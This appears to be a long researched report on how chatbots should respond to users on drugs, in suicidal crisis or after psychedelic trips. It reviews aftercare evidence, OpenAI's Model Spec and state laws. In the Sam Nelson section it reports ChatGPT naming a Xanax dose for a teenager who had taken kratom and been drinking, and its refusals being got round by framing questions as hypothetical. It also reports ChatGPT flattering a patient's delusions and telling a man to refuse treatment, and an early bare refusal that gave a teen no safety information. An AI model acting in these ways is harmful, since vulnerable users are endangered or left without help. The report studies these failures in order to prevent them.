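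People who have taken an illegal drug may also avoid outside help because they fear prosecution. Most US states give some legal protection to people who call for help in an overdose, but the rules vary and many users won't know them. The conversation with the chatbot can also become evidence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data between January and June 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of the earlier 75, affecting 84 accounts. With hundreds of millions of users, the chance that any one drug conversation reaches the police this way is tiny, but a scared person may not weigh it calmly. Fireside reduces this fear by permanently separating phone numbers from its records of conversations.

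The largest drawback of automatically alerting someone may be that some suicidal users stop confiding in the chatbot, which companies can't see in their logs. Suppose a chatbot helps 20% of the suicidal users who confide in it, and automatic alerts would raise this to 30%. If 100 people would confide without the policy, 20 of them would get help. With the policy, at least 67 would have to keep confiding for more than 20 to get help, so the policy fails if more than a third stop. The percentages are invented, and the example favors the policy by assuming that an alert never does harm. But a fifth of the people surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues feared what would happen if they told a professional, so a loss of that size isn't far-fetched.

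A chatbot should usually ask the user before it contacts anyone else. It could offer to help them message a friend, and send an alert without consent only when someone's life is in immediate danger. It should also explain the limits of privacy before the user confides in it, because someone who first learns about them when responders arrive at their door is unlikely to trust a chatbot, or perhaps a doctor, again.

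Wilcox suggests a gentler option, in which a trained person joins the conversation and asks what is going on. The user wouldn't have to dial a number or tell the story again. Staffing this would be difficult. Roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. If each had one 29-minute conversation, the average length at Fireside, that would take about 580,000 hours, or more than 19,000 people each spending 30 hours a week in conversation. Many users would refuse the offer and some flags would be wrong, so the number of staff needed could be much lower. A company could start with users who say they have a plan and want to talk to someone, then publish how many accepted and how they were a week later.

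## What help do people need afterwards, and can a chatbot give it?

After a psychedelic session or a suicidal crisis, people need someone to check on them, help making sense of what happened (called "integration" after a psychedelic session), and a quick way back to treatment if they get worse. Researchers have tested follow-up after suicidal crises in dozens of trials, and it seems to prevent some further attempts. There is much less evidence that integration works, and almost none on whether a chatbot can provide either kind of help.

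### What aftercare includes

In psychedelic therapy, aftercare begins with staff checking that the drug has worn off before the patient goes home. Most adult trials then include two or more integration sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, according to *Toward a framework for psychedelic clinical trials in adolescents*. The session monitors lead these conversations, going over what the participant felt and saw, returning to anything frightening or unresolved, and helping them interpret any insights.

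Staff also need to notice when someone is getting worse. At each contact, they should ask directly about sleep, suicidal thoughts and any new sense of having special powers or a mission. One call the next morning isn't enough, because most serious adverse events in trials happened more than two days after participants took the drug.

Support for participants in psychedelic trials often ends when the trial does. Those interviewed for *Participant experiences and recommendations for psychedelic clinical trials and future treatment delivery* wanted integration to continue, preferably with a therapist who understood psychedelics. One went on to an ordinary eating disorder service, where the therapist was kind but knew less about psychedelics than the participant would have liked. Some described feeling desperate when their symptoms returned and they could not get the treatment again.

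### Does integration work?

None of the studies described here gave people the same drug session and then compared those who did integration with those who didn't. The evidence is mostly correlational. In a Norwegian internet survey, *Contextual and experiential aspects of the psychedelic experience*, integration had a stronger link with wellbeing than preparation, setting or intention. But a good trip may be easier to integrate than a bad one, and people who feel better may conclude that they integrated the experience well.

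Practitioners also disagree about what integration is. In *Psychedelic Integration Needs a Behavior Plan* (Psychedelics Today, 2026), the behaviour analyst Gianna Biscontini cites an analysis that found 24 definitions and ten developed approaches. She proposes recording what people do differently afterwards, such as whether they get out of bed more regularly or see their friends again. These records wouldn't prove that integration caused a change, since the drug or the passage of time could also explain it. But they would help identify people who feel transformed while their lives stay the same or get worse.

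### What do people with lasting difficulties need?

A minority of people who take psychedelics have problems that last for months or years. For *Practitioner perspectives on extended difficulties and optimal support strategies following psychedelic experiences*, Argyri, Krecké and colleagues (2025) asked 28 people who treat or support them which problems they see most often and what helps. The practitioners were seven psychiatrists, seven psychotherapists or psychologists, seven integration coaches and seven retreat facilitators.

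Practitioners most often described existential distress. Clients kept searching for answers about death, God, time or whether anything is real, and some found that the trip had contradicted everything they believed. Practitioners also often described panic, a shaky or inflated sense of self, and feeling cut off from the body or the world. Some clients struggled with painful memories or fantasies that had surfaced during the trip. Others were bitterly disappointed that the drug hadn't cured them, and a few of these then lost interest in integration.

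The practitioners most often recommended individual therapy, followed by meditation and grounding. They also recommended support from family or peers, help with making sense of the experience and, for some people, medication. But in earlier research that Argyri and colleagues cite, people who had been through such difficulties mentioned peer and community support almost twice as often as therapy. For existential distress, they found educating themselves more helpful than therapy. Practitioners may favour the help they provide, while users may turn to peers partly because they can't find a suitable therapist.

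Many users also said that simply being heard and validated had helped. A chatbot can offer something like this, but it has to validate the experience without endorsing every belief that came out of it. If someone thinks they met God and received instructions, the chatbot can safely reply "That sounds terrifying," but not "You were chosen for a reason."

Fourteen people interviewed for *Navigating groundlessness* described personal or spiritual growth after working through existential distress. The study provides little evidence of how often this happens, because it focused on people who had overcome their difficulties.

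Some people need a doctor, and specialists are scarce. Scientific American's *New psychedelic clinics treat rare post-trip harms* describes a clinic at Johns Hopkins, the first in the United States to specialize in problems that follow a psychedelic trip. It saw only ten patients in its first year. About half of its patients have HPPD, a lasting visual disturbance, and most of the others became manic or psychotic after a trip. The clinic offers appointments in person or, within the state, by video or phone. A clinic in Berlin sees 150 to 200 patients a year, some of them remotely from other countries.

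Tomislav Majić, who directs the Berlin clinic, has met patients who lived with HPPD for more than 20 years before seeking help. They hadn't known where to go or that treatment existed. A chatbot could be very useful to people like them just by explaining that doctors recognize the condition and can treat it. It should still recommend an eye examination, because halos and flickering lights can have other causes.

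### Follow-up after a suicidal crisis

Only 35% of patients attend a follow-up appointment within a week of leaving hospital, and 55% within a month, according to figures cited in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026). Several methods therefore bring the follow-up to the patient.

One form of help is a safety plan, a short written list that a patient and clinician make together. It covers the patient's own warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact, professional help and steps to make their surroundings safer. In 2018 Stanley and colleagues published a study of 1,640 patients at Veterans Affairs emergency departments that compared a safety plan and follow-up phone calls with usual care. According to *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, patients who had the plan and calls were about 45% less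 likely to engage in suicidal behaviour over six months, and about twice as likely to attend at least one outpatient mental health appointment. The study wasn't randomized, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* incorrectly calls it a randomized trial.

A randomized trial has since found a similar benefit. In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people in two US jails who had attempted suicide or had suicidal intent in the past month. The analysis covers the 655 released into the community. Everyone received a year of monitoring and emergency referrals. One group also made a safety plan in jail with a clinician, who phoned them after release.

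The researchers counted suicide attempts, preparations for an attempt, related hospital stays and suicide deaths. With the plan and calls, there were 1.82 of these events per person per year, compared with 3.11 without them, a reduction of 42%. The result is particularly relevant here because 39% of participants had a history of psychotic symptoms, 33% had a history of mania or hypomania, and 85% had recently had problems with alcohol or drugs. Psychedelic trials would exclude many of these people.

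The raw counts suggest where the benefit came from.

| Suicide events in the year after release | Monitoring and referrals only (313 people) | With safety plan and calls (342 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| One | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Two to nine | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Ten or more | 8.6% | 3.5% |

More than half of each group had at least one event, so the plan and calls don't seem to have prevented people's first crisis after release. The main difference is that fewer people who were given the plan and calls had ten or more events. The overall result was similar when the researchers capped the most extreme counts. Participants were supposed to receive at least four calls, but only 27% completed that many, and the average was 2.4. We can't tell from the trial whether more calls would have helped more, or how much of the benefit came from the plan.

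Caring messages are even simpler. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Jerome Motto sent letters to patients who had dropped out of care, with lines such as "We hope things are going well for you", and asked for nothing in return. National Elf Service's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts* reports fewer suicides among patients who received the letters than among those who didn't.

Later studies have been less encouraging. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a programme that posted nine cards over a year to people who had contacted the Veterans Crisis Line. Results were almost identical whether a clinician or a fellow veteran signed the cards. The researchers also compared recipients with callers who hadn't received cards, most of whom had called before the programme began. Nearly 8% of each group attempted suicide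 within a year, though recipients were more likely to use mental health care. That comparison wasn't randomized, and the COVID-19 pandemic had begun by the time the cards went out.

According to Penn State, a randomized trial of caring messages in US soldiers and Marines found no effect on its two main measures, which were current suicidal thoughts and suicide-risk incidents. But people who received the messages reported fewer suicide attempts and were less likely to have had any suicidal thoughts during the study.

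Brief follow-up seems to help. Homan and colleagues pooled 23 randomized trials of brief therapy, calls, letters and similar methods, and found that they reduced the odds of another suicide attempt by 28%. If 20 out of 100 people would otherwise have made another attempt, about 15 would with follow-up. The plausible range is wide, from a 5% to a 46% reduction in the odds.

The evidence was strongest for brief therapy. But researchers don't know how much of the benefit comes from the content and how much from knowing that another person remembers you, as National Elf Service points out. A chatbot could deliver much of the content, but it might do little good if people benefit because a particular nurse took the trouble to call. The veterans' cards came from strangers, while the jail calls came from a clinician the person had met. This fits the idea that the relationship matters, but the studies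 differed in too many other ways to settle the question. Researchers could test it by sending everyone the same check-in messages and randomly assigning whether the messages come from a chatbot or from a clinician the person knows.

### Which parts could a chatbot take on?

Help with keeping a journal is probably the easiest kind for a chatbot to give. The day after a trip, it could help the user record what happened before retelling changes the story. It should ask what they saw, felt and did, and leave questions about meaning for later. The record should keep the user's own words, because a polished version may add significance that the experience didn't have.

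A chatbot could also store a safety plan, remind the user about appointments and bring up the plan when the user mentions one of their warning signs. Safety plans on phones already exist. *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits* reports that users like them and that two pilot studies found less suicidal thinking, but the earlier studies followed people for no more than three months. Many people stop using such tools. *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students* describes adding caring text messages to a safety planning app, partly to keep students engaged.

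A journal kept over several weeks could show changes that a single conversation can't. Suppose someone usually sleeps seven hours, then reports six, four and three on successive nights after a trip, along with a growing list of business ideas. Each entry might look harmless alone, but together they are a good reason to see a doctor that day. The chatbot would need to know how the person slept before the trip, and it would miss the pattern if they stopped writing. No study described here has tested whether chatbots notice such changes in time.

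Another promising use is helping the user write a one-page note for an appointment, covering what they took, when they took it, how they have slept since and what they find hardest to say aloud. This could be especially helpful if the therapist knows little about psychedelics. The note should leave out the chatbot's theories about the trip, because the therapist might mistake them for the user's.

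### What happened when therapists were involved?

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a chatbot used between therapy sessions, though it did not involve psychedelics or people in crisis. A clinician and graduate students led four weekly group sessions for Romanian students with mild to moderate anxiety or depression. Between sessions, participants could practise the same techniques with a chatbot built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and share the conversations with the therapist.

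Of the 19 students who started, 17 finished. They were active on the chatbot on a median of 23 of 34 days but exchanged a median of only 15 messages in total, so most used it lightly. Anxiety fell by an average of three points on a 21-point scale, and the researchers recorded no harm or inappropriate replies. The study had no control group, so the group sessions or the passing of time could explain the improvement. The researchers also excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts, a current psychiatric disorder or psychiatric medication. The results support a larger trial with similar students, but they aren't evidence that the approach is safe for someone recovering from psychosis.

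Tulbure and colleagues also cite a pilot in which 12 psychiatric inpatients had three to six sessions with ChatGPT. The patients accepted it and reported a better quality of life, but the study was tiny. A 2024 analysis of 18 randomized trials of mental health chatbots, most likely older ones, found modest improvements that had often faded by three months. Such early fading is a problem for aftercare because existential distress after psychedelics lasted 17 months on average in one study that Argyri and colleagues cite.

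### How can a chatbot make integration worse?

Someone who can't stop asking what their trip meant can keep getting new interpretations from a chatbot every few minutes, and each one can raise another question. Practitioners often recommend grounding for people stuck in this way because it interrupts the repetitive thinking. In one exercise, the person finds five things they can see, four they can touch, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. A chatbot can also suggest this exercise, but it then has to stop talking about the trip.

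Interpreting memories is especially risky. Some clients in the study by Argyri and colleagues wondered after a trip whether they had been abused as children. Such a memory could be real or false, and a chatbot can't tell which. It should take the distress seriously and suggest a therapist trained in trauma. It shouldn't ask leading questions or help fill in missing details, because a suggestible person may later remember those details as fact.

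Another danger is ego inflation, which *Ego Inflation After Psychedelics* (Woolfe, 2026) defines as an undue rise in someone's sense of their own importance, knowledge or power. The Buddhist teacher Chögyam Trungpa argued that people can turn any spiritual experience into a source of pride, and Woolfe applies this even to the weakened sense of self that psychedelics produce. One psychiatrist in the practitioner study described a client convinced of being "the new messiah". Nobody has properly measured how common ego inflation is after psychedelics, though other lasting problems, such as anxiety and feeling cut off from people, appear to be more common than delusions about oneself.

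Other people normally help keep such ideas in check. Woolfe cites the anthropologist Adam Aronovich, who notes that in traditional societies the community decides who is a shaman. A sycophantic chatbot can grant a similar status in seconds, without input from anyone who knows the person. ChatGPT did something like this when it told Shah and Morrin's patient that he had completed a level of enlightenment.

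Woolfe advises people to remember that feeling certain isn't evidence, to distinguish a passing state from a lasting change in character, and to delay major decisions by a few months. A chatbot could quite easily help people follow this advice. If a user wants to sell their house and open a retreat centre, it could write down the plan, set a date to review it and ask which friend might disagree. Some decisions shouldn't wait, such as leaving a violent partner or seeing a doctor.

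People can come to depend on a chatbot even when it gives good advice. Tulbure and colleagues warn that a reassuring, always available chatbot may lead people to put off therapy while their condition gets worse. Talking only to a chatbot could also prolong the isolation some people feel after a trip, which practitioners want peers and family to relieve.

Memory features can make all of these problems last longer. Suppose a user types, four hours after taking LSD, that they have a mission to unite the world's religions. If the product saves this as "user's goal: unite the world's religions", the chatbot may base career or relationship advice on it the next month. A safer note would include the date and the drug, record the idea as something the user said at the time, and prompt the chatbot to ask whether they still believe it. Deleting the idea could be a mistake, because its return weeks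 later might be an early sign of illness.

### When should a chatbot suggest a pause?

A chatbot should suggest a pause when the conversation is making the problem worse. Signs include asking the same question about the trip night after night, losing sleep to keep chatting, becoming more certain without new evidence, and wanting to take the drug again soon to complete an unfinished insight. Nobody appears to have tested these signs, so companies should check whether acting on them helps people or just annoys them.

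The chatbot should make a specific suggestion. It could propose that the person wait until the weekend to think about what the trip meant, and help arrange dinner with a friend or a session with a therapist in the meantime. It could still answer questions about train times or homework. This is much gentler than the temporary ban on ChatGPT that the hospital's doctors imposed on a patient who was already psychotic.

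A user who has barely slept for days and feels chosen needs a doctor as well as a break from talking to the chatbot, because a break isn't treatment. If the user is suicidal, the chatbot shouldn't suggest a break until another person is with them or on the phone.

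## How should a model behave when the user is intoxicated or in crisis?

When someone on a drug asks a chatbot for help, it can refuse and refer them elsewhere, try to keep them safe until another person arrives, or act as a purpose-built sitter under clinical supervision. For a general-purpose chatbot, trying to keep them safe until someone arrives seems best. That means answering questions about danger, never suggesting a dose and repeatedly trying to involve another person. No study seems to have compared these approaches, so the choice has to be based on a few cases, clinical practice and judgement.

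### Three positions

The case for refusing is that a chatbot has too little information about the user and the drug, and that a persistent user may persuade it to break its rules. Few people who work in harm reduction want chatbots to refuse every question about drugs, but several think the job needs a person. Virdi's *When ChatGPT Gives Drug Advice* quotes the educator Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, who credits the bonds between workers and drug users with saving lives. Joshua White of the Fireside Project told Virdi that chatbots validate users endlessly, while a person can sense when validation is dangerous. He also worries that chatbots give definite answers about substances that scientists have hardly studied. White runs an alternative staffed by people, so he isn't neutral, but both concerns fit the cases of delusion described earlier.

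The usual argument against refusing drug questions is that the user still has the drug and may instead ask a forum or a friend who is also intoxicated. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured how often chatbots refuse these questions or what happens to people afterwards.

Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon defend harm reduction in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*. They want chatbots to follow the same principle as American doctors, who can't prescribe a drug such as psilocybin in ordinary practice but may counsel patients who take it. The American Society of Addiction Medicine recommends "education and counseling on safer drug use". By this standard, a chatbot should explain which combinations are dangerous and how to recognize an overdose, and refer people to human services, but it should not help anyone buy or make a drug.

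The main objection is that a kind answer can still be wrong. In 2024, Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health and her colleagues tested AI answers to real questions from Reddit recovery forums. Clinicians often rated the answers as warm and of high quality. But some answers endorsed detoxing at home when it needed medical supervision, gave wrong helpline numbers or failed to respond properly to suicidal thoughts. Curtis told Filter, in *Harm Reduction Without Humans*, that such errors are more dangerous when the answers sound credible, because people trust them.

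Curtis sees potential in AI for people recovering from drug problems, but only if it is clinically tested first, has firm limits on medical advice, has a plan for emergencies and has people who keep checking its answers. Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs also wants human supervision, and wants people who use drugs to be involved from design to evaluation. Neither was talking specifically about AI trip sitters, but a responsible one would need to meet these conditions. However, a specialised sitter might encourage people to take a drug alone because they think someone competent is watching.

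### Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old Californian, first asked ChatGPT about drugs in November 2023. He wanted to know how much kratom would get him high. Kratom is a plant that acts as a stimulant in small amounts and a sedative in larger ones. He said he was trying to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT refused and told him to see a health professional. "Hopefully I don't overdose then," he wrote, and closed the tab.

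Over the next 18 months, Nelson also used ChatGPT for help with homework, computer problems, and his anxiety and depression. ChatGPT's refusals became less firm over that time. It gave him detailed advice on taking cough syrup, made playlists for the experience and, according to Filter, recommended a larger amount next time so that he would hallucinate more vividly. He could sometimes get past a refusal by calling his question hypothetical.

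In May 2025 he told his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, how risky his drug use had become. He went to a clinic, and they agreed on a plan. The next day she found him in his bedroom, and emergency workers couldn't revive him. He had taken alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a mixture that can slow breathing until it stops.

Shortly after midnight that night, Nelson had told ChatGPT how much kratom he had taken and asked whether Xanax would ease his nausea. It warned him against combining Xanax with other depressants such as alcohol, but also said Xanax might calm his body, named a dose and offered to help further if he still felt sick in an hour. Virdi reports that the chat began with a question about 7-OH, a stronger compound derived from kratom, so he may have taken something more dangerous than the plant. Nobody can know whether he would have taken Xanax anyway. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026.

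The case complicates the argument for refusal. ChatGPT at first refused to answer a teenager who had said he was afraid of an overdose, and it gave him no safety information. But if it had kept refusing, it would not have suggested Xanax on the night he died.

Harm reduction practitioners would not have suggested Xanax either. Mohawk Kellye calls it a misconception that harm reduction workers can safely give dosing advice. The chatbot should have told him that Xanax on top of kratom could stop his breathing and that no amount was safe to recommend. It should also have asked whether he had been drinking, warned that nausea could be an early sign of an overdose, and told him to call Poison Control, or an ambulance if he felt very drowsy.

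But a model has to keep to that standard for months. One that discusses drugs every week has many more chances to fail, and OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training can degrade over long conversations. The Petrie-Flom Center article says models should distinguish questions about staying safe from requests for help with drug use. Nelson's last question shows how hard that is. He was asking how to feel less sick, which sounds like a safety question, but answering it directly meant advising him to take another drug.

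### Would a specialised chatbot have helped?

Cranstoun, a British harm reduction charity, and Substancy, a digital health company, made Drugbot. Harm reduction professionals helped shape it in 2023 and were the only people with access at first. A public version came out that December. Its makers have since changed it in response to anonymous feedback, for example by adding a way to find local services.

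Drugbot doesn't discuss buying or making drugs, recommend medicines or tell people how to detox. If a user mentions signs of overdose risk, a wound or injecting for the first time, it should direct them to human help. Paige Hoe of Cranstoun calls Drugbot "the doorway, not the destination", a much more modest role than watching over someone for six hours.

If Drugbot works as Filter describes, it would have refused to recommend Xanax and might have referred Nelson to a person much earlier. But its makers have published no results showing that it prevents overdoses or gets more people into services. Nelson might not have used it, either. He was already using ChatGPT for his homework and had told it about his arguments with friends. Most people in sudden trouble will probably turn to whatever is already on their phone, so specialised chatbots can't replace good behaviour by general-purpose ones.

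How a chatbot should respond also depends on whether the person has already taken the drug. Someone who is still planning to take it can find a sober friend to stay with them, so the chatbot should decline to be their only sitter and explain why, while still answering questions about dangerous combinations. Once the drug is working, declining only takes away help, so the chatbot should stay in the conversation even if it would have advised against the plan.

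### Should a chatbot have a pharmacist's duty to warn?

One argument for harm reduction is that a chatbot giving personal advice about drugs has taken on a role similar to a pharmacist's and should have similar duties. American pharmacists once had little legal responsibility beyond filling prescriptions correctly, but some state courts have since required more of them.

| Case | What the court expected of pharmacists | What a chatbot would do |
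|---|---|---|
| *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (Pennsylvania, 1986) | Check with the patient or doctor when a prescription lacks adequate instructions | Ask for missing facts before answering |
| *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (Indiana, 1994) | Stop refilling a dangerous drug if the patient is using it unreasonably fast | Notice when a user's drug use is escalating |
| *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (Illinois, 2002) | Warn about an allergy already in the pharmacy's records | Warn about a combination the user has described |
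| *Cottam v. CVS* (Massachusetts, 2002) | Give complete warnings after taking on the job of giving them | Avoid partial warnings that make a danger seem under control |

The *Happel* case is the closest match. The pharmacy's computer had flagged the patient's allergy, and the court considered a phone call a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent. Nelson had told ChatGPT what he had taken, and a warning would have taken even less effort than a phone call. *Cottam* also fits, because a warning about alcohol followed by a dose of Xanax could suggest that Xanax was fine as long as he didn't drink.

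The comparison with a pharmacist is imperfect because a pharmacist knows what is in the bottle and can call the doctor who prescribed it. A chatbot has nobody to call, and its user may have bought a pill from a stranger without knowing what it contains. A pharmacist who refuses a refill also keeps the drug from the patient, at least for a while, but when a chatbot refuses to help, the user still has the drug.

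The duty to notice escalation also creates a privacy problem. To notice a pattern over 18 months, a chatbot must keep a record of someone's drug use for 18 months, and many people turn to chatbots precisely because they don't want such a record. Supporters of the comparison say that companies wouldn't need to monitor anyone more closely, because a chatbot would have to act only on information it already holds, but this is true only within a single conversation. Users could decide whether to allow a long-term record, as long as the product explains the choice clearly. The duties to ask, warn and be complete are easier to adopt because they need no long-term memory.

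### What do OpenAI's rules ask of ChatGPT?

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The details below come from the October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI reorganized the document on October 29, 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 version is probably still a fair guide, though individual rules and examples may have changed.

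In one example in OpenAI's 2025 rules, a user says they might kill themselves, and it is a violation for the model to reply "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" and add a hotline number. The model should instead acknowledge the person's feelings first, then suggest talking to someone they trust and give crisis numbers. It should avoid "unrealistic reassurances", diagnoses and recommendations of particular medicines, and should never change the subject or leave the conversation. The rule against leaving fits poorly with OpenAI's later plan to let ChatGPT end some chats about violence, since a user in crisis may talk about both suicide and violence.

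The recommended reply to a delusion depends on whether the user seems distressed. If someone calmly says that newscasters can read their thoughts, the model may suggest coincidence and ask about times when the broadcast didn't match. If the person is frightened, the model should recommend a clinician or someone they trust and mention emergency help. If a user who hasn't slept for two nights wants to fly to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots", the model should encourage rest and a conversation with someone else instead of searching for tickets.

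These replies are sensible but would need changes for someone on a drug. None includes a question about what the user has taken. The reply to the frightened user is more than 130 words long, which is a lot to read when the letters seem to move.

OpenAI treats emotional reliance as particularly serious. Its 2025 rules forbid any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions", and no user or developer can override this. An explicit instruction can generally override the rule on supporting people in mental health discussions. OpenAI also said in 2025 that before releasing future models, it would test them for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide.

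The 2025 rules leave considerable room for harm reduction on drugs. One of OpenAI's highest principles is that ChatGPT users should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", and Mowshowitz found those principles unchanged in 2026. On medical questions, the model should provide information but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. Naming a dose of Xanax for Nelson would seem to break that rule. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes extra care for users under 18 when they ask about dangerous substances or want to keep unsafe behaviour secret, but Nelson was already too old for those protections when he first asked about kratom.

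Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue more, while OpenAI relies more on rules for action. Rules make it easier to say when a model has failed. Character might help more in a situation that no rule describes, such as when a user is on LSD, hasn't slept and wants to fly to Iceland. But an emphasis on character wouldn't remove the need for good examples, and Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new ones have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.

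Published rules also describe only what a company is aiming for. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec.

### What can a chatbot copy from clinical practice?

Unlike a monitor in a trial, a chatbot should begin by asking what the person took, when they took it and who is nearby. It should also check for signs of a medical emergency before discussing anything else. If the user can't answer, the chatbot has another reason to involve another person quickly. It should keep its replies short and ask only one or two questions at a time.

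Monitors don't interpret visions or argue about them, and a chatbot can follow the same rule. If the user says that everything is one, the chatbot can respond to how that feels and ask whether they are sitting somewhere safe. OpenAI's suggestion to look for times when the belief didn't hold may work well with a calm, sober person. During a trip, it could start the kind of argument monitors try to avoid, so it makes more sense the next day.

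The chatbot should discourage the user from taking more of any drug and encourage them to postpone decisions that are hard to undo, such as resigning, sending money or announcing a revelation.

A chatbot should also never tell someone to refuse, stop or skip treatment, as ChatGPT did with the man in the London hospital. It doesn't have to defend every prescription, since patients may have good reasons to dislike a medicine and often have the right to refuse it. It can help them write down their objections and questions for the doctor, who can examine the patient and knows what else they are taking.

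A model should also be honest about its limits, but the usual medical disclaimer isn't very useful. The share of AI answers that include one fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025, according to the Petrie-Flom Center article. If a model can't see the user or call anyone, saying so would help more than putting "I am not a doctor" back into every answer.

Most of this also applies to someone who is suicidal or manic without having taken anything. The biggest difference is that the chatbot can't promise the state will end in a few hours. It should ask a suicidal user directly about their plans and whether they are safe right now, and encourage a manic user to see a doctor that day. In both cases, it should keep talking while the person contacts someone.

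### Choices made while sober

Before taking a drug, a user could choose a friend for the chatbot to contact, ask for short replies, and tell the chatbot not to act as a spirit guide or help with messages to an ex-partner. They could then add protections but not remove them until a set time.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a user's later instruction normally replaces an earlier one. But a developer's instructions outrank the user's, so an app could store the choices a user made while sober as its own instructions to the model. The app shouldn't rely on the model to find those choices in the chat, because ChatGPT drops part of a conversation that gets too long for the model to process. It gives priority to the newest and most relevant messages, and the user may not know what has been dropped.

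A chatbot that disobeys the person typing may seem paternalistic. Under the 2026 rules that Mowshowitz quotes, a model may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as "a decision the user has already made". An advance choice largely avoids this problem, because the user really has made the decision and the chatbot only has to remember it.

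Some advance choices shouldn't be binding. Sophie Rottenberg instructed ChatGPT not to refer her to professionals, and it was right to ignore that. Users should always be able to ask for more help, and to reject the friend they chose if that person is the danger. As a rule, an advance choice may limit how the chatbot acts on a user's impulses, but should never limit the user's access to help.

The time limit shouldn't depend on the user saying they feel normal. In the Basel trials, the effects of LSD lasted up to 20 hours, so a 24-hour limit would cover most trips with some margin. It would be too short for someone who becomes manic afterwards, and anyone who wants to escape the limits can open another chatbot. The feature would help people who want to be held to their plans, but nobody appears to have tested it.

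### "I took too much"

Suppose a user in the United States is home alone and writes "I took too much". They might be frightened after taking mushrooms, have mixed alcohol with medicine, or have just attempted suicide.

"What did you take, and when? Call 911 now if you have chest pain, trouble breathing or might pass out" is a better reply than "I can't help with drug use. Please contact a healthcare professional," which doesn't mention an ambulance. It is also better than "You're safe. Let go and trust the journey," because the chatbot can't verify that the person is safe.

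The user answers that they took mushrooms an hour ago and that the walls are breathing. The chatbot still needs to know two things, so it could ask, "Did you take anything else, even medicine? Were you trying to hurt yourself?" Explaining how psilocybin affects the brain would be a weak reply.

If the user has taken lithium or an unknown pill, the chatbot should send them to Poison Control straight away, or to 911 if they have worrying symptoms. If they were trying to hurt themselves, the chatbot should tell them to call 911 even if they feel fine, since some overdoses cause few symptoms at first. It should stay in the conversation while they call.

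In this example, the user says no to both questions and is just very scared. The chatbot replies, "That sounds frightening. If it was only mushrooms, it should fade over several hours. I can't call anyone for you. Who could come over?" The user names a friend, Dana. The chatbot writes, "I took mushrooms and I'm scared. Can you come over now?" for the user to copy, instead of giving advice on how to ask for support. If Dana doesn't answer, the chatbot suggests another friend, then a psychedelic support line that is open at that hour.

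While waiting, the user writes that they finally understand everything and must post it online before they forget. The chatbot could say, "That feels important. Write it down and decide tomorrow whether to post it. Has Dana answered?" It should not offer to help with the post or call the idea a delusion.

Then the user asks whether eating the remaining mushrooms would complete the insight. It is better for the chatbot to reply, "No. Please don't take more, and don't drink alcohol," than to weigh the benefits against the risks. If the user asks whether to take their regular evening medicine, the chatbot should refer them to Poison Control rather than guess.

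When Dana arrives, the chatbot can show her a brief summary of what the user took, when they took it and which symptoms need an ambulance. Then it should let the two of them talk. If the user writes the next evening that they still haven't slept and now have a mission, the chatbot should stop saying that the mushrooms will wear off and tell the user to see a doctor that day.

Some of these replies have more support than others, and almost none of the evidence comes from chatbots.

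| Part of the conversation | What supports it | Evidence or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for physical danger first | Ordinary emergency practice | Established practice, untested for a chatbot |
| Asking about self-harm | Standard suicide care, though a "no" proves little | Established practice, untested in this situation |
| Saying the effects should fade over several hours | Timings in the Basel trials | Evidence, but for known doses of a pure drug |
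| Calm reassurance | The Johns Hopkins sessions | Evidence, but for trained people in the room |
| Getting Dana to come | Survey link between poor social support and harder trips | Correlation and judgement |
| Advising against more mushrooms | Survey link between higher doses and harder trips | Correlation and judgement |
| Neither confirming nor disputing the insight | What monitors do, and cases where chatbots encouraged delusions | Mostly judgement |
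| Very short replies, and waiting a day to post | How the drugs affect attention and judgement | Judgement |

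## What rules should companies follow?

Before release, companies should test their chatbots with simulated users who are suicidal, manic or on a drug. They shouldn't sell any chatbot as a replacement for a human sitter, and they should protect what people write in crisis or in an altered state as carefully as a clinic protects its records. The law requires only part of this. American states have acted quickly, but their crisis rules mainly cover suicide and self-harm, and none of the state laws described here mentions users on drugs.

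### What do the state laws require?

According to Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), a survey published by an app maker, the United States has no federal statute on therapy or companion chatbots. State legislators have been more active, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills this year.

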